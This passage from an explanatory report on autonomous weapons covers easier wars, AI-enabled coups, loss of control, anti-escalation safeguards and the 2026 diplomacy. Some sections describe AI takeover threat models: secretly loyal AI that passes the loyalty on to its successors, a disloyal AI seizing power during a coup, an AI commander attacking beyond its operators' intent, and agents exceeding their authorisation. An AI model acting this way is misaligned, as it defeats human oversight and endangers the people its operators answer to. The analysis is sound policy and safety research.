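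A strong state that attacked a weak one would face less opposition at home. The weaker side could not deter the attack by threatening to kill soldiers, so it might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between states of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and co-authors expect more small clashes, any of which might grow. They also worry that journalists and elected officials would learn less about a war with few people on the battlefield, which would make war crimes easier to hide.

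Deaths from additional wars could offset the lives that autonomous weapons save. Suppose these weapons reduce the deaths in an average war by 30%. Total deaths would still rise if wars became more than 43% more frequent, because 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

Aguirre applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. Let N be the number of soldiers' lives that the machines save, W the number of people who would die in a nuclear war, and d the amount by which the machines raise the probability of one. The machines cost more lives than they save, on average, if

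d × W > N, which means d > N/W.

If N is 50,000 and W is one billion, the low end of Aguirre's range, then d only has to exceed 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Even if the machines saved 500,000 soldiers, an increase of one in 2,000 would cancel the benefit. The arithmetic is right, but nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of nuclear war, or even be sure that it would be an increase. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war slightly less likely, the same formula would give a strong argument for using them.

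### The evidence for and against

The 2024 paper is a position paper with no data on whether governments with autonomous weapons start more wars. Past use of remotely flown drones gives some support to the idea that they would. Aguirre notes that the United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain countries, and it might show even less if it expected less harm to bystanders.

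Comparing countries before and after they bought armed drones would give better evidence, but it would still be seriously flawed because governments that expect to fight are also the most likely to buy weapons. A rise in attacks might show only that they had already planned to attack.

Recent wars are partial evidence against the theory. Russia invaded Ukraine and kept fighting despite enormous losses among its own soldiers. If a government can ignore such losses, replacing soldiers with machines removes a restraint that was already weak. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran with weapons that people aimed, and mostly kept its soldiers out of the enemy's reach. Long-range missiles and aircraft had already lowered the risk to the attacker, so autonomy continues an old trend. Autonomy would matter most where armies still need people close to the fighting, such as in a ground invasion.

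Cheap drones also help defenders, and have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army. A government that expects an invasion to fail has good reason not to start one. So whether autonomous weapons make war more attractive depends partly on whether they favour attack or defence, which may change as the technology does.

Together with the drone wargames, the evidence is better for more frequent small attacks than for more large wars. Small attacks could become more frequent within a few years, since this does not require weapons much more advanced than today's. The change would be hard to notice because no single war would have autonomy as its only cause.

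### The threat to open AI research

Simmons-Edler and co-authors, AI researchers who criticise these weapons, fear for their own field. The software that helps a delivery robot find its way or a phone recognise a face can also guide a weapon. If governments come to see AI as decisive in war, they may try to keep it from their rivals.

In a 2025 follow-up paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments could block publications, restrict researchers' travel or discourage work with foreign universities. They add that a university laboratory that accepted military money might have to follow secrecy rules, and they expect export controls on AI software similar to some that already exist for AI hardware. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, likewise warns that militarising civilian AI research could limit academic freedom and international cooperation.

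Secrecy could also make the weapons themselves worse, because outside researchers find many of the faults in AI systems. But autonomous weapons would be only one reason for secrecy. Companies already keep their best methods secret from competitors, and governments also worry about the use of AI in cyber attacks and biology. Banning autonomous weapons would probably leave most of the pressure for secrecy in place.

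The 2025 paper also suggests that uncertainty about how well AI weapons work could lead to fighting. Governments may overestimate the weapons for fear of falling behind, and may want a real conflict to test them in. There is no known case of a government starting a war to test its software, though armies do value combat experience.

### Forces that need nobody's consent

Rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In 1989, some Chinese officers also resisted orders to act against protesters in Beijing, but the government found other units that would shoot. A ruler with machines that always obeyed would not need to find willing soldiers.

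This is one part of the argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which comes from Forethought, a research institute. They are mainly concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack. They describe three ways in which it could help a small group to seize power:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders ahead of the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs.
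- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody who helps to build the AI could make it serve them while it appears to serve the public. If AI systems design their successors, each generation could pass the hidden loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or take over military robots that belong to somebody else.

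The authors illustrate this with a story set in 2030. The head of a US government AI project makes every new system secretly loyal to him, and the armed forces adopt the systems. When he disagrees with the president, he has robots surround the White House, and the generals cannot call them off.

The best evidence that AI could enable a coup comes from ordinary coups, some of which succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. A plotter would therefore not need to control every weapon in the country. Researchers have also built experimental AI systems that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but those demonstrations are far from showing that a hidden loyalty could go unnoticed throughout an army. No AI-enabled coup has taken place, and armies still need people to maintain, arm and transport their machines.

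### Is a coup the right thing to fear?

The LessWrong post *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that Forethought focuses on the wrong event. It says that military coups are rare in wealthy democracies, and that modern leaders usually take power by means that look legal and are often popular, citing Hitler, Putin, Orbán and Erdoğan. Such a leader only has to deter likely opponents from resisting and does not need most people's active help. Once in control, the leader could take over AI-enabled forces as they arrived.

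The Forethought paper does include heads of state among the likely plotters, and it discusses the gradual weakening of democratic institutions. The disagreement is therefore about emphasis, and the critic is probably right about how most seizures of power would begin. Autonomous weapons seem more important later. An elected leader who has captured the courts may still lose popularity, and then has to rely on police officers and soldiers who have neighbours among the protesters. If machines replaced the police and soldiers, the leader could stay in power without popular support for much longer.

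Repression needs far less advanced technology than the Forethought scenario does. Bonnie Docherty, who directs Harvard's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative, expects police and border guards to use autonomous weapons too, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. A government could therefore acquire them for policing long before anyone planned a coup. Aguirre agrees that autonomous weapons could help states use violence against their own citizens, but he is unsure whether this would make those states more or less stable.

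Readers of the Forethought summary raised other objections. One reader thought outside hackers were as much of a threat as insiders, so limiting access to a few trusted people would not be enough. Another warned that leaders might use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on trusted supervisors, because whoever chooses the supervisors could choose allies.

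Others asked whether a human dictator would be preferable to an AI takeover. If a human takeover destroyed a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed nearly all of it, preventing the human takeover could do more harm than good by making an AI takeover more likely. One reply argued that the two dangers tend to come together. Most people would oppose the plotters, leaving them few humans to watch their machines, so a coup would give a disloyal AI system an excellent opportunity to seize power itself. The system might even leave the new ruler in place for a while and let him believe he was in charge.

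A coup that relied mainly on machines would need robots that can guard buildings and control streets, as well as drones that can kill. Machines could make repression easier well before they can hold a capital city. The 2030 date in Forethought's story is an illustration, and its summary gives no probability for it.

### Weapons that act against their operators' intent

Protecting people from a coup may require weapons that can refuse orders. Aguirre points out that human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, so a weapon that always obeys removes an old barrier to atrocities, but that a weapon able to refuse may also refuse a lawful order to stop. Giving weapons this ability to reduce the risk of seized power may therefore increase the risk of lost control.

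Weapons can get out of control by malfunctioning, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. The longer-term fear is that an army will give a goal and command of weapons to an AI capable of making plans, and that the AI will pursue the goal in a way its operators would have forbidden. If the system is fast, hard to understand or able to work around its restrictions, the operators may not notice in time or may be unable to stop it.

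Suppose an army tells an AI commander to keep enemy drones away from a base. The operators expect it to shoot down any drone that approaches, but it calculates that destroying the drone factory across the border would keep drones away more reliably. The operators failed to state a limit that any human officer would have taken for granted. The AI is pursuing the goal it was given, and its software has no bug in the ordinary sense.

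Aguirre observes that as AI weapons improve, the danger shifts from their incompetence to their competence. Testing and better training data should reduce misidentified targets, but they may do less to stop a system that performs well in every test from finding an unexpected solution in a real battle. War makes such surprises harder to prevent, because an army wants its weapons to be predictable to their users but not to the enemy.

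Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Maas and co-authors note that machine-learning systems often reach their stated targets in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond what people had authorised. These cases show that capable AI can depart from its operators' intent, but the agents did not command weapons, so the cases do not show how often an armed system would do so or how much harm it would cause.

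The main reason for doubt is that the software on today's drones recognises targets and steers towards them, but cannot make plans of this kind. Drones also run out of power within minutes or hours, and people have to recharge and rearm them. Armies care a great deal about obedience and would probably withdraw a system that ignored orders. A lasting loss of control would require AI that could defeat or deceive the people responsible for it, or an army that could no longer manage without it.

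However, a planning system can influence what drones do without being on board. If officers approve nearly everything that a decision-support system such as Maven proposes, its errors can reach the battlefield even though it has no authority to fire.

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI disobeying them. Garcia argues that automation shifts decisions from people to machines in ways that nobody may have chosen or fully understood. Software might sort the reports, then rank the targets, then assign the weapons, and each step can be sensible by itself. People may still be able to reject the result but no longer know enough to see why they should. This is easier to foresee than an AI rebellion, and some of it is already happening.

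Estimates of when fully autonomous weapons will arrive are rough. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2025) gave May 2031 as their median date for a G20 country to field lethal AI weapons with no human in the loop, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2029 to 2037. Only 17 people had answered, and they presumably had something more advanced in mind than missile defences, which already meet the functional definition. Fielding a weapon that needs no approval is also different from giving command to an AI system that can plan. Nobody has a reliable date for that, partly because it depends on how much authority governments choose to hand over.

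### How the risks compare with a flash war

The time scales and scales of harm in this comparison are rough judgements, since none of the five has happened in its full form.

| Risk | Trigger | Speed | Scale | Reversibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash war | A false reading or misjudged act between automated forces | Seconds to minutes for the first exchange, hours or days for a wider war | From a few wrecked drones to nuclear war | Leaders can stop early, but not undo deaths or the loss of vital weapons | Market crashes, false alarms and one exploratory wargame; no known case |
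| Mass killing | A person, group or government decides to kill many people | Hours or days to attack, longer to prepare | Dozens of deaths for an armed group, perhaps 100,000 or more for a state | None for the dead | Cost estimates and Ukraine's drone production; no known case |
| Easier wars | Leaders expect few of their own soldiers to die | Years | Many small conflicts, some of which could grow | Governments can change policy, but deaths add up | Plausible reasoning and mixed history; no direct test |
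| Seized power | A leader or insider gains forces that obey only them | Days for a coup, years for a gradual takeover | A whole country, possibly more | Very difficult once rulers no longer need people's cooperation | Ordinary coups and experiments with hidden goals; no known case |
| Lost control | A capable AI system pursues a goal in a way its operators did not intend | Minutes for a single incident, years for a gradual loss | From one wrong attack to a global catastrophe | Easy if people can still switch the system off, perhaps impossible if they cannot | Unintended behaviour in civilian AI; no known case with a planning system in command of weapons |

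## Safeguards against runaway escalation

A runaway exchange between two forces ends if any step in the loop fails, from a false reading to the enemy's reply. Each proposed safeguard works on one or two of these steps. Some also need the enemy's cooperation, which makes them harder to arrange and trust.

### What one side can do alone

An army can require more evidence before its weapons fire. The program described earlier mistakes one harmless flash in 10,000 for a launch and raises about 100 false alarms for every true one. If the weapon also needs a match from a second sensor with the same error rate, and the two sensors err independently, only one in 10,000 of those false alarms remains, or one for every 100 real launches. The second sensor should be of a different kind, such as a radar, because two cameras pointed at the same sunlit water will not err independently. Requiring a match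 also makes the weapon miss more real attacks. If each sensor detects 95% of launches, the two together confirm only about 90%.

Requiring a person to approve the first shot can also prevent a false alarm from starting an exchange. If people rejected nine in ten false alarms, runaway exchanges would start a tenth as often, though the record of air defence crews suggests nine in ten is optimistic. Neither measure slows an exchange that has already begun.

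A government could also declare a "shoot second" policy, under which its autonomous weapons may return fire but never fire first. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* lists this among the ideas that officials, officers and researchers considered at a CNAS workshop in 2023. Under such a policy, a weapon that mistakes a glint for a rocket would still shoot, because its software would treat the glint as an attack. The policy is much safer if the weapon must detect a hit or an explosion before it returns fire.

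Limits on area, duration and targets reduce the number of weapons that can join an exchange of fire. In the worked example, six systems saw each shot and each fired back with probability 0.2, for a gain of 1.2. If only the drone under attack could fire back, and only once, the gain would drop to 0.2. Even if that drone always fired back, the gain could not exceed one, and it would be lower if some shots destroyed their targets. This restriction would take away some of the swarm's ability to defend its members together, which is one reason an army would buy a swarm.

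An automatic stand-down limits the replies over time. A weapon might stop after three shots, for example, and wait for a person to let it continue. This can work even if the enemy has nothing similar, because the loop needs both sides. Suppose that each Blue shot provokes 1.2 Red shots and the reverse, so that the shots multiply by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 over a full cycle. If Blue alone cuts its replies to 0.5 per shot, the product falls to 0.6. After one false shot by Red, the expected total is

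(1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.6) = 3.75 shots,

compared with about 1,400 within a minute if neither side holds back. Red fires 2.5 of those shots on average and Blue 1.25, so Blue pays for its restraint by taking twice as much fire as it gives.

The more shots Red fires in reply to each of Blue's, the more restraint Blue needs to keep the exchange from growing. If Red fires 1.2 shots for each of Blue's, Blue must fire fewer than 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 for each of Red's. If Red fired five, Blue would have to stay below 0.2. Blue does not know how strongly Red will respond, and if the attack is deliberate, Red will go on shooting whatever Blue does. One-sided restraint therefore suits cheap patrol drones in peacetime much better than weapons that guard an aircraft carrier. Where such restraint is suitable, the arithmetic supports the experts in the CNAS and Hoover wargame, who wanted the United States to adopt safety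 protocols even if China refused.

### Keeping the swarms apart

Distance between opposing swarms slows each round of escalation. It also lowers the gain, because a drone cannot return fire if it can't detect the shot or reach the shooter. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes a minute to cross 1.5 kilometres. A five-minute delay, about as long as the USS Gettysburg took to order a ceasefire, would require 7.5 kilometres between the swarms, or 90 kilometres if they carried missiles that flew at 300 metres per second.

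A rule that keeps rivals' weapons a set distance apart is easy to check, unlike a rule about software, because each side can measure the distance with its own radar. The CNAS workshop considered areas where both sides would limit or ban autonomous weapons. But one side cannot keep the distance alone, since the other can always close it. Rivals also need separation most where they claim the same water, and a government that keeps its drones 90 kilometres from a disputed reef may seem to have given up its claim. A boundary can itself cause escalation if either side lets its weapons fire automatically at whatever crosses it, such as a drone that has lost its GPS signal.

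### A circuit breaker for both sides

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a circuit breaker for military AI in a paper for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Between them, they have worked in the military and in finance. Under their proposal, states would agree on an "escalation metric" that rises with, for example, the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require all military AI, including decision-support systems, to contain a circuit breaker tied to that metric. If the fighting grew too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

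The metric would have to react much faster than the proposed one. Armies open new fronts over hours or days, but two swarms could exchange hundreds of shots in a minute. A count of shots would suit a flash war better. In the worked example, the expected total passes 50 shots after about 26 seconds. A breaker set at 50 would therefore stop the exchange while it was still small and before most people understood what was happening.

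Brown and his co-authors admit that a battlefield, unlike a stock exchange, has no central authority to trip the circuit breaker. Each army would need its own breaker and its own count of shots. The counts would differ because each side's sensors miss different shots, so one side would pause slightly before the other, which matters little if the gap is a round or two. Cheating matters more, since an army gains by disabling its own breaker if the enemy's still works. Brown and his co-authors use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, to explain why military AI might escalate, but the same game also explains why armies might cheat on the breaker.

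They also concede that a pause could favour an aggressor. An invader might seize an island with moves that stay below the threshold, and the breaker would then freeze the defender's counterattack. They suggest a metric that captures subtler aggression, and rules that let defenders respond proportionately. But after a false alarm, both sides think they are the defender. If each answers one shot with one shot, the gain is exactly one, and the exchange does not die out by itself. The authors accept that defenders may lose some skirmishes in order to avoid a wider war, but few governments would commit in advance to accepting such losses on their own territory.

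An attacker could also use decoys and false signals that look like hundreds of shots to trip the enemy's breaker just before a real attack. Continued surveillance would help the attacker too, because the drones that show commanders the battlefield can also find the next targets. Requiring better evidence before the breaker trips would make deception harder but slow the breaker's response.

One precedent cited for international cooperation is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors can visit factories, count shells and take samples. A circuit breaker, however, would be code that an army could remove with an update the night before a war.

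The more practical part of the proposal needs no treaty. The Pentagon's AI office would simulate escalation and use the results to test breakers. Nobody yet knows how often a breaker would trip by mistake or how much a side would lose by pausing first, and the simulations could show both. An army could then fit its own weapons with breakers that make them stand down automatically.

### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

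Rivals could also agree on how their uncrewed weapons should behave near each other. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Naval officers also met regularly to review recent incidents. The agreement did not limit how many weapons either side had.

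It is widely credited with making dangerous encounters rarer, but its effect is hard to isolate because relations were already improving in the early 1970s. CNAS (2021) cites it as a case of the two superpowers cooperating to avoid miscalculation.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as a forum where states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. The CNAS workshop discussed more demanding versions, in which states might give notice before sending autonomous weapons into disputed areas, set up a dedicated hotline, mark or signal how autonomous a craft was, and share what they learned from accidents and near misses. The idea may have had little scrutiny. According to Founders Pledge, which funded the project, one workshop participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than ever before.

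The rules about visible conduct should carry over fairly easily. A drone can keep its distance and follow the collision rules for ships, and the other side can see whether it does. But existing agreements often leave out craft without crews. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. The American and Chinese rules of 2014 for encounters at sea seem to have the same gap, because they define a military vessel partly by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew. Diplomats could fix this with a new definition.

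Other parts of the 1972 agreement depended on human captains. A captain who steered too close risked a reprimand and the lives of his crew. He could also explain his decision afterwards, while the engineers behind a drone's software may not know why it turned. And unlike one captain's bad judgment, a software fault affects every drone running the same version. An agreement for autonomous weapons would therefore need to require something the 1972 agreement did not, that countries ground or restrict similar drones after a malfunction until engineers find the cause.

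Signals showing whether a craft is autonomous would be useful only if states used them honestly. A light or radio code could warn a ship's crew that nobody was steering a nearby craft, so hailing it by radio would not help. But a state could mark a remotely controlled craft as autonomous to make other ships keep away, or mark an autonomous one as remotely controlled to make them expect human restraint.

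The case for negotiating now is that rules are easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapons. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the technology is mature enough for military use, but that its future form can still be influenced. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) adds that hostile countries have agreed on such rules during earlier periods of tension and military innovation. However, War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures seemed likely to fail in a full-blown crisis. If so, their main benefit would be to reduce the collisions and mistaken shots that could start a crisis.

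### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) identifies several conditions that make arms control feasible: states know exactly what they must refrain from, they can comply, they can check that others comply, and the agreement does not need too many members. A minimum distance between swarms meets these conditions well, but a ban on firing without human approval meets them poorly, mostly because compliance is hard to check. Arms control can improve stability even if it only partly succeeds.

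A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside, because the difference is in the software. Inspectors also can't watch for rare materials or specialized equipment. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons need no ores or centrifuges, and that much of the technology comes from ordinary commercial products. An inspector who could read the code would still have to confirm that every drone ran that version and that nobody changed it the next day. No army would willingly show its code to an enemy, who could search it for weaknesses.

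The workshop's draft therefore covered all uncrewed craft, whether or not a person was controlling them. Many remotely controlled drones will probably have some autonomy in reserve anyway, in case the enemy jams their links. Jamming eventually reveals which drones lack that reserve, as Founders Pledge observes, because they may stop working properly, but by then the war has started.

### Glass-box records

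Arms-control researchers have proposed checking what a weapon did instead of what it could do. A "glass box" is a tamper-resistant record of each attack, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would work in four steps:

1. The weapon and its control station record the sensor data, the software's classification, what the operator saw, any command and the time of each.
2. A program turns the record into a short code called a hash. One common method produces 64 characters, however long the record is, and changing a single frame of video produces a completely different code.
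3. The army immediately sends the code to a neutral body or to its rival, but keeps the record secret.
4. After a disputed attack, the army hands over that one record. Inspectors compute the code again, and if it matches the one they already have, nobody has altered the record since.

This protects most military secrets, because no one can learn anything useful about the record from the code. It also addresses the problem that an apology proves little. A government that says its drone fired at a glint could show the glint, how the drone classified it and when. It could only have faked this evidence before it knew anyone would ask.

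A matching code does not prove that the original record was true. An army could feed the recorder false data or have a program press the "approve" button. Even a genuine record shows only that a person approved the attack, not how carefully. Combat may destroy the drone, jamming may block the transmission of the code, and a state could secretly keep some weapons without recorders. Refusing to hand over a record would at least look suspicious.

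None of this can stop an exchange while it is happening. Inspectors need hours or days to examine a record, but two swarms could use up their ammunition in minutes. The records matter afterwards, when governments have to decide whether the first shot was an attack.

### Hotlines and the US–China channel

Hotlines are also a safeguard for that later period. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI becomes more autonomous. A prompt call to explain a malfunction could help if the caller's weapons had stopped firing and a record supported the explanation.

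On 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing uses "AI".

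The channel began as a dialogue, not a military hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met to create it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

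Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to handle civilian cases, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites or accidentally shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends using the channel regularly outside emergencies so that it works during one, and handling clearly adversarial incidents between states elsewhere. A drone that fires by mistake would be hard to classify this way, because the two governments would be calling each other to find out whether the shot was adversarial. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers agreed red lines on autonomous military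 escalation too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

The Chinese and US militaries are holding separate talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to work on crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls this the working group's fourth meeting, while UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls it the first, perhaps meaning the first since the summit. From 18 to 20 November, the two militaries met in Shanghai and reviewed how they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Horowitz suggests building an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on these maritime talks, which would be an obvious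 place to add uncrewed craft to the rules.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the same maritime talks as a model for AI. They argue that such talks last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The record is mixed, though. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and the two countries used it little after they agreed in November 2023 to restore it. An earlier AI dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If a government cuts off contact to show anger, the channel is most likely to be unavailable in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

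Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

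If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its scope depends largely on what counts as a "major" military action. A patrol drone returning fire at another drone probably would not qualify, even though a flash war would start with that kind of exchange.

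## What regulators are asked to put first

Most safeguards against runaway escalation need an understanding between a few rival armies. The most widely supported diplomacy aims instead to protect people from autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. In 2026 it produced an agreed text but no commitment to a treaty. Governments, campaigners and researchers disagree about whether such a treaty should come first, or exist at all.

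### The experts' text of September 2026

The text comes from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties to the convention. The group had to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. It met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, though some accounts give the 5th because the chair stopped the clock and delegates kept working into the night.

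The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a week later at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, records his list of the contents:

- a description of the weapons
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them
- a requirement of control and human judgment
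- measures to reduce risk at every stage of a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description matters most because it determines which weapons the other parts cover. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" on their own. Hours before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch put the group's shared understanding on record in a session that the United Nations transcribed. Under that understanding, the description applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. It covers a system that finds the members of a class of targets named by the people planning the attack, but not one for which they have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

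On that reading, the text does not cover Ukraine's target lock, because a person picks the target. It does cover a drone with orders to attack any tank in a valley, and a swarm that may fire at whatever fires at it. The drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 are harder to classify. If planners had marked particular parked bombers, those might count as a specific group, but "any bomber on this airfield" is a class. Decision-support systems such as Maven are not covered because they do not attack anything themselves, so the text would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab.

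### What it does for civilians

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty's statement of 1 September, describes the draft, whose most detailed protections were in paragraph 36. That paragraph required a responsible chain of command so that a person could judge whether an attack was lawful. It listed limits on the scale of an attack, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and the operators had to be able to switch the weapon off.

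Limits on how long and where a weapon may operate address a real problem, because a commander's judgment about civilians goes out of date while the weapon circles a suburb. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people. Docherty wanted such a ban and was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

The text became weaker in the final days. In den Bosch deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of 3 September, shows that Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Russia and the United States then insisted on further changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version does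 not mention design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft referred to international law in general.

In den Bosch's summary mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. This requirement may preserve part of what predictability and explainability were meant to achieve, but it gives engineers much less to test.

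### What it does about escalation

The chair's summary does not address escalation or accidental war because its chosen framework is humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, whatever their reason for starting. Two swarms could destroy each other over an empty sea without any violation of that law. The UN Charter prohibits starting a war and still binds every state, but a text confined to humanitarian law gives no guidance on keeping the decision to start one in human hands.

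Some of the limits in draft paragraph 36 would slow a flash war anyway. A limit on area can keep rival drones apart. A limit on the number of engagements works like an automatic stand-down if it applies to the whole force rather than to each drone. In the earlier example, 1,000 drones could each fire only once, and an exchange that escalated still reached about 310 shots. Being able to switch a weapon off helps if the communications link works and someone acts within a minute or so.

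The rule that only a human can change the mission may be less useful than it looks. On the last day, Türkiye put on record that the rule does not preclude autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". For a swarm, self-protection can mean shooting back, so on Türkiye's reading an army could follow the rule and still let its drones return fire autonomously whenever they are shot at.

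The cuts also affect both kinds of risk. Traceability would help investigators find out why a drone hit a bus, and would help a rival government check that a drone had fired because it mistook a glint for a target. Predictability matters to villagers as well as to the enemy's commander. Few people in Geneva seem to have argued that keeping these words would help stability, although they could have.

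### The votes in New York

Diplomats at the UN General Assembly have been more willing to mention escalation. In December 2024 they adopted a resolution that lists miscalculation, escalation, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports. It led only to informal talks, because the United States and a few others strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

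The first vote on lethal autonomous weapons, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023, was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and China, Israel and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold exchanges on military AI more broadly, which could include decision-support systems. The United States and Russia both voted against, according to the United Nations.

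In October 2026 the committee went further and approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with the support of 163 states, according to Anews, which quotes a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Such resolutions are not binding. They show how many governments want a rule, but a small state that will never own a swarm has the same vote as one that is building thousands.

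### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In August he and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their call for one, saying that the conference offered "the clearest path available" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted them finished within a year.

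The conference instead gave the experts' group two more years. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, says some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

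UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and its new one is to develop the instrument itself, but any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Consensus makes that likely. If each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting to a text, and they decided independently, the text would pass with probability

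0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

Real objections come mostly from states with weapons to protect, so they are neither random nor independent. More than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty during the conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. In September the figure had been 76, including 70 parties to the convention.

### Where the main states stand

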